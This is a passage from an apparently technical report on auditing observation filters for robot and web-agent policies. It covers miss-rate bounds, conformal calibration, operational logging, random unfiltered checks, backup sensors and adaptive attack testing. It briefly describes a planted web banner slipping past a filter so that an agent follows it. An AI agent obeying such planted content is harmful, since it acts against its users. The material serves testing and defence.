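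Testing 200 summaries with nine pairs of runs each would take 1,800 pairs. The same study's method for improving summaries would take about 350, because it tests every summary with one pair, the worse half with a second, and the worse half of those with a third. This works well for summaries that often cause failures. If a missing fact causes failure in only one run out of ten, the first pair will usually look normal and the summary may be dropped from further testing.

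With camera images, the edit itself can change the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models by erasing an object that the model had named as a reason for its action. Five people rated three erasing tools, and the researchers used the highest-rated one. They also discarded images with traces of the erased object, such as the red glow of taillights after the car had gone. They judged the size of a model's reaction by comparing it with the model's reaction to blank camera images. An auditor who restores an object has the original pixels, so only the edges of the patch can look wrong.

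Asking the policy which objects it used is a poor way to audit the filter. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of a model's written reasoning altered its path much less than blanking its cameras did.

An unchanged action can also be misleading. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after researchers had removed it, and closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, because it was repeating a learned motion. A paired test of such a policy would find almost no effect from any omission, even though the omitted item could matter to a better policy.

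Policies trained only on filtered images are the hardest to test. A policy that learned from objects on a black background has never seen a complete kitchen, so it may act differently on the full image just because the image is unfamiliar. It may also ignore a wine glass that the auditor restores to the image, because the filter hid every glass during training. The auditor can reduce the first problem by restoring the glass in the filter's own format, for example by unmasking the glass and leaving the rest of the background black. The second problem requires an outside reference, such as a planner with access to the full scene or a person who knows whether the glass should change the action. The auditor could also train a second policy on full images, but any difference in behavior between the two policies might then come from the training instead of the filter.

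Even with a suitable policy, a paired test can miss a false inclusion. If a planted banner gets past a web filter, it appears in both the full page and the filtered one, so the agent may follow it both times. To catch such errors, the auditor must also remove items the filter kept. Distortions show up in the overall comparison, but the auditor can't locate them by restoring deleted objects. A stale filter shows up only if the auditor makes comparisons late in the task as well as at the start.

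### How rare the misses are

Finding an omission doesn't show how often the filter makes them. If the filter misses an item with probability p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A test of 200 cases with no misses therefore rules out miss rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

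| Miss rate to rule out | Relevant cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 22% (break-even for the blocked path, penalty 20) | 13 |
| 2.2% (break-even for the blocked path, penalty 200) | 135 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A filter is useful only if its benefits exceed its harms. If the filter misses one case in the test, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test cases, so ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% or higher takes about 4,700 cases.

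Only cases that contain a relevant item count toward the measured miss rate. If one trip in ten has an obstacle, 3,000 relevant cases would take about 30,000 ordinary trips, so placing obstacles on purpose requires far fewer trips. The cases must also be independent. A camera recording 20 frames per second produces 3,000 frames of one wine glass in two and a half minutes, but those frames are closer to one case than to 3,000. If only 30 of 3,000 varied cases involve a cable on the floor, the filter could catch all 30 and still have a true miss rate of almost 10% for cables.

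In conformal calibration, the auditor chooses an acceptable miss rate α and then adjusts the filter to meet it. The filter must give every item a score, with lower scores for more relevant items. The auditor collects n relevant items and sets the cutoff at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest. With 99 items and α = 5%, the cutoff is the 95th score. If a new relevant item comes from the same kind of situation, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the existing scores, so the filter has at least a 95% chance of keeping it. A target miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 relevant items. With fewer, the rule sets no finite cutoff and the filter has to keep everything.

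In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025), Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues used this method to filter passages that a search system had found for a language model. One version scored passages by similarity of meaning and another by GPT-4o's ratings. Both kept roughly the intended share of relevant passages or more, for targets from 60% to 95%. At the 95% target on one collection, the similarity version removed 22% of the text and the GPT-4o version removed 47%, and answers became slightly more accurate. Keeping the 25 top-ranked passages preserved only 68% of the relevant ones, and keeping the top 30 preserved only 76%.

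The study measured omissions directly, which few filter studies do, but no agent acted on the text. A language model labeled what was relevant, and people checked only a tenth of the labels. If that model overlooked a warning, the calibration also treated the warning as irrelevant. A filter may also keep evidence for an action while dropping evidence against it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets a separate guarantee for each side. With α = 5%, evidence for each side has at least a 95% chance of being included, and the chance that both are included is at least 90%.

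Changing a robot's filter also changes where the robot goes, so the robot may see obstacles from positions the calibration test did not cover. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Perceive With Confidence* by scoring each environment on its worst robot position. They calibrated an obstacle detector using about 400 environments with chairs. For each environment, they found how much the detected boxes had to grow to cover every chair from every sampled position. They then set the enlargement so that a new environment would be safe with a probability of at least 85%. The enlargement was 0.73 meters, compared with 0.02 meters when they averaged over positions instead.

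The worst-case version avoided collisions in 90% of trials on a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts, while the averaged version hit a chair in half of them. With 30 trials, a true safety rate as low as about 76% could produce the 90% result. The study measured collisions and missed obstacles as well as task completion, but none of the obstacles moved. Enlarging boxes also gives little protection against an object the detector misses completely, since only a neighboring box could grow to cover it.

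The 85% and 95% guarantees are averages over the kinds of situation used for calibration. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes that such an average can hide large differences between cases. If cables make up 5% of the relevant objects, a filter can drop every cable and still meet a 95% target.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the expected error rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. With a 5% target and a distance of 0.1, the limit becomes 15%. An operator who moves a robot from an office to a hospital seldom knows this distance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested language models on tasks such as extracting data from text. A fixed calibration missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset, and the paper recommends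 checking again after any such change.

That paper also derives how often a system must decline to answer to meet its target. For a filter, declining could mean passing on the full observation. If the filter makes a harmful omission in 10% of cases and the operator accepts 1%, the system must skip filtering in at least (0.10 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 9% of cases. This minimum assumes a perfect warning signal, so a real system would have to skip filtering more often.

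The 3/n rule and the calibration of relevant items measure only omissions, so a filter that keeps everything passes, however many irrelevant items it includes. They also miss distortions unless the auditor checks the content of what the filter kept, and they miss stale filters unless the test cases include scenes that change after the filter makes its selection.

### Finding failures in operation

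No test before release can cover every workplace, so operators need ways to notice omissions later.

| Method | Main costs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of removed content | storage, privacy, reviewers' time | false inclusions; stale filters if the log ends with the first frame; distortions if it lacks the filtered output |
| Random unfiltered checks | extra computing or reviewers' time | false inclusions; any error that occurs between checks |
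| Alarm from another sensor | hardware, false alarms | omissions of things that take up no space; most false inclusions |
| Adaptive attacks | expert time, many queries | stale filters if testers attack one observation at a time; accidental errors unlike the attacks |

A useful log contains the original observation, the filtered one, the time of each selection, and the model and prompt versions. Some agent systems already save part of this. According to Min and colleagues' follow-up study, systems such as OpenClaw may archive the full history before compressing it.

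A camera that records 20 frames per second at 100 kilobytes per frame produces about 7 gigabytes an hour. To limit storage, a robot could keep only the last few minutes of images and save them after a collision, an emergency stop or a human takeover. That would preserve few of the filter's unnoticed omissions, so the robot should also save some periods at random. Recordings of homes and inboxes contain private information, which limits how long an operator should keep them. Someone also has to review the logs for them to help prevent failures.

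In a random unfiltered check, the system computes what the policy would have done with the full observation, but doesn't carry out that action. Not carrying it out matters on the web, where the full page may contain an attack that the filter would have removed. The checks have to be random because checks made only after a failure, as in LENS, miss omissions when the task still succeeds.

Suppose the system checks a random 1% of the filter's decisions and always recognizes a harmful omission when it checks one. On average, the first omission it catches will be the hundredth to occur, however rare omissions are. If it recognizes only half of the omissions it checks, the first one caught will be the two-hundredth on average. Random checks can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but they are too slow to prevent the first accident. For actions that an agent can't undo, such as deleting emails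 or making a payment, it makes more sense to check the filter's decision every time.

A person or a language model can review what the filter removed. The reviewer should see a list of the removed items, since language models are better at judging items they are shown than at noticing that something is missing. If a model does the review, a different one from the filter's is preferable because the same model may repeat its mistake.

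An independent sensor can raise an alarm immediately. A program could use raw data from a depth camera to check whether something occupies space that the filtered image shows as empty, and stop the robot arm when someone's hand enters an erased area. This can also catch objects missing from the planner's object list, which a collision check on that list would miss.

The second sensor helps less if it fails in the same situations as the filter. If each misses 1% of hazards and the failures are independent, together they miss one hazard in 10,000. But if the sensor also misses 30% of the hazards that the filter misses, perhaps because glass is hard for both to detect, together they miss 30 in 10,000. Giving the sensor a different viewpoint can reduce this overlap. Liao, Cheng and colleagues found that adding roadside sensors improved object detection for cars, but that the change of perspective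 could introduce errors in the objects' positions.

False alarms are the main practical problem. At 20 comparisons per second, a sensor that raises one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons would stop the robot about seven times an hour. Operators may be tempted to delay or disable the alarm, much as Uber delayed emergency braking. Depth data also can't show that the filter has removed a warning label or mistaken bleach for water. A web agent has no second physical sensor, but a simple program could search the raw page for prices, warnings and confirmation buttons and compare them with what the agent received.

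Ordinary tests and random checks mainly cover situations that come up by chance. In an adaptive attack test, testers search for the worst situations by moving objects, rewording text or changing the lighting. They query the filter after each change and keep the changes that bring it closer to an error. They should also attack each defense after adding it, as Li and colleagues did in their work on token compression.

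Testers should repeat each successful attack while giving the agent the full observation instead of the filtered one. If a robot knocks over a glass either way, fixing the filter alone won't prevent it. A successful attack shows a fault but not how often it occurs in normal use, and a failed search may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.
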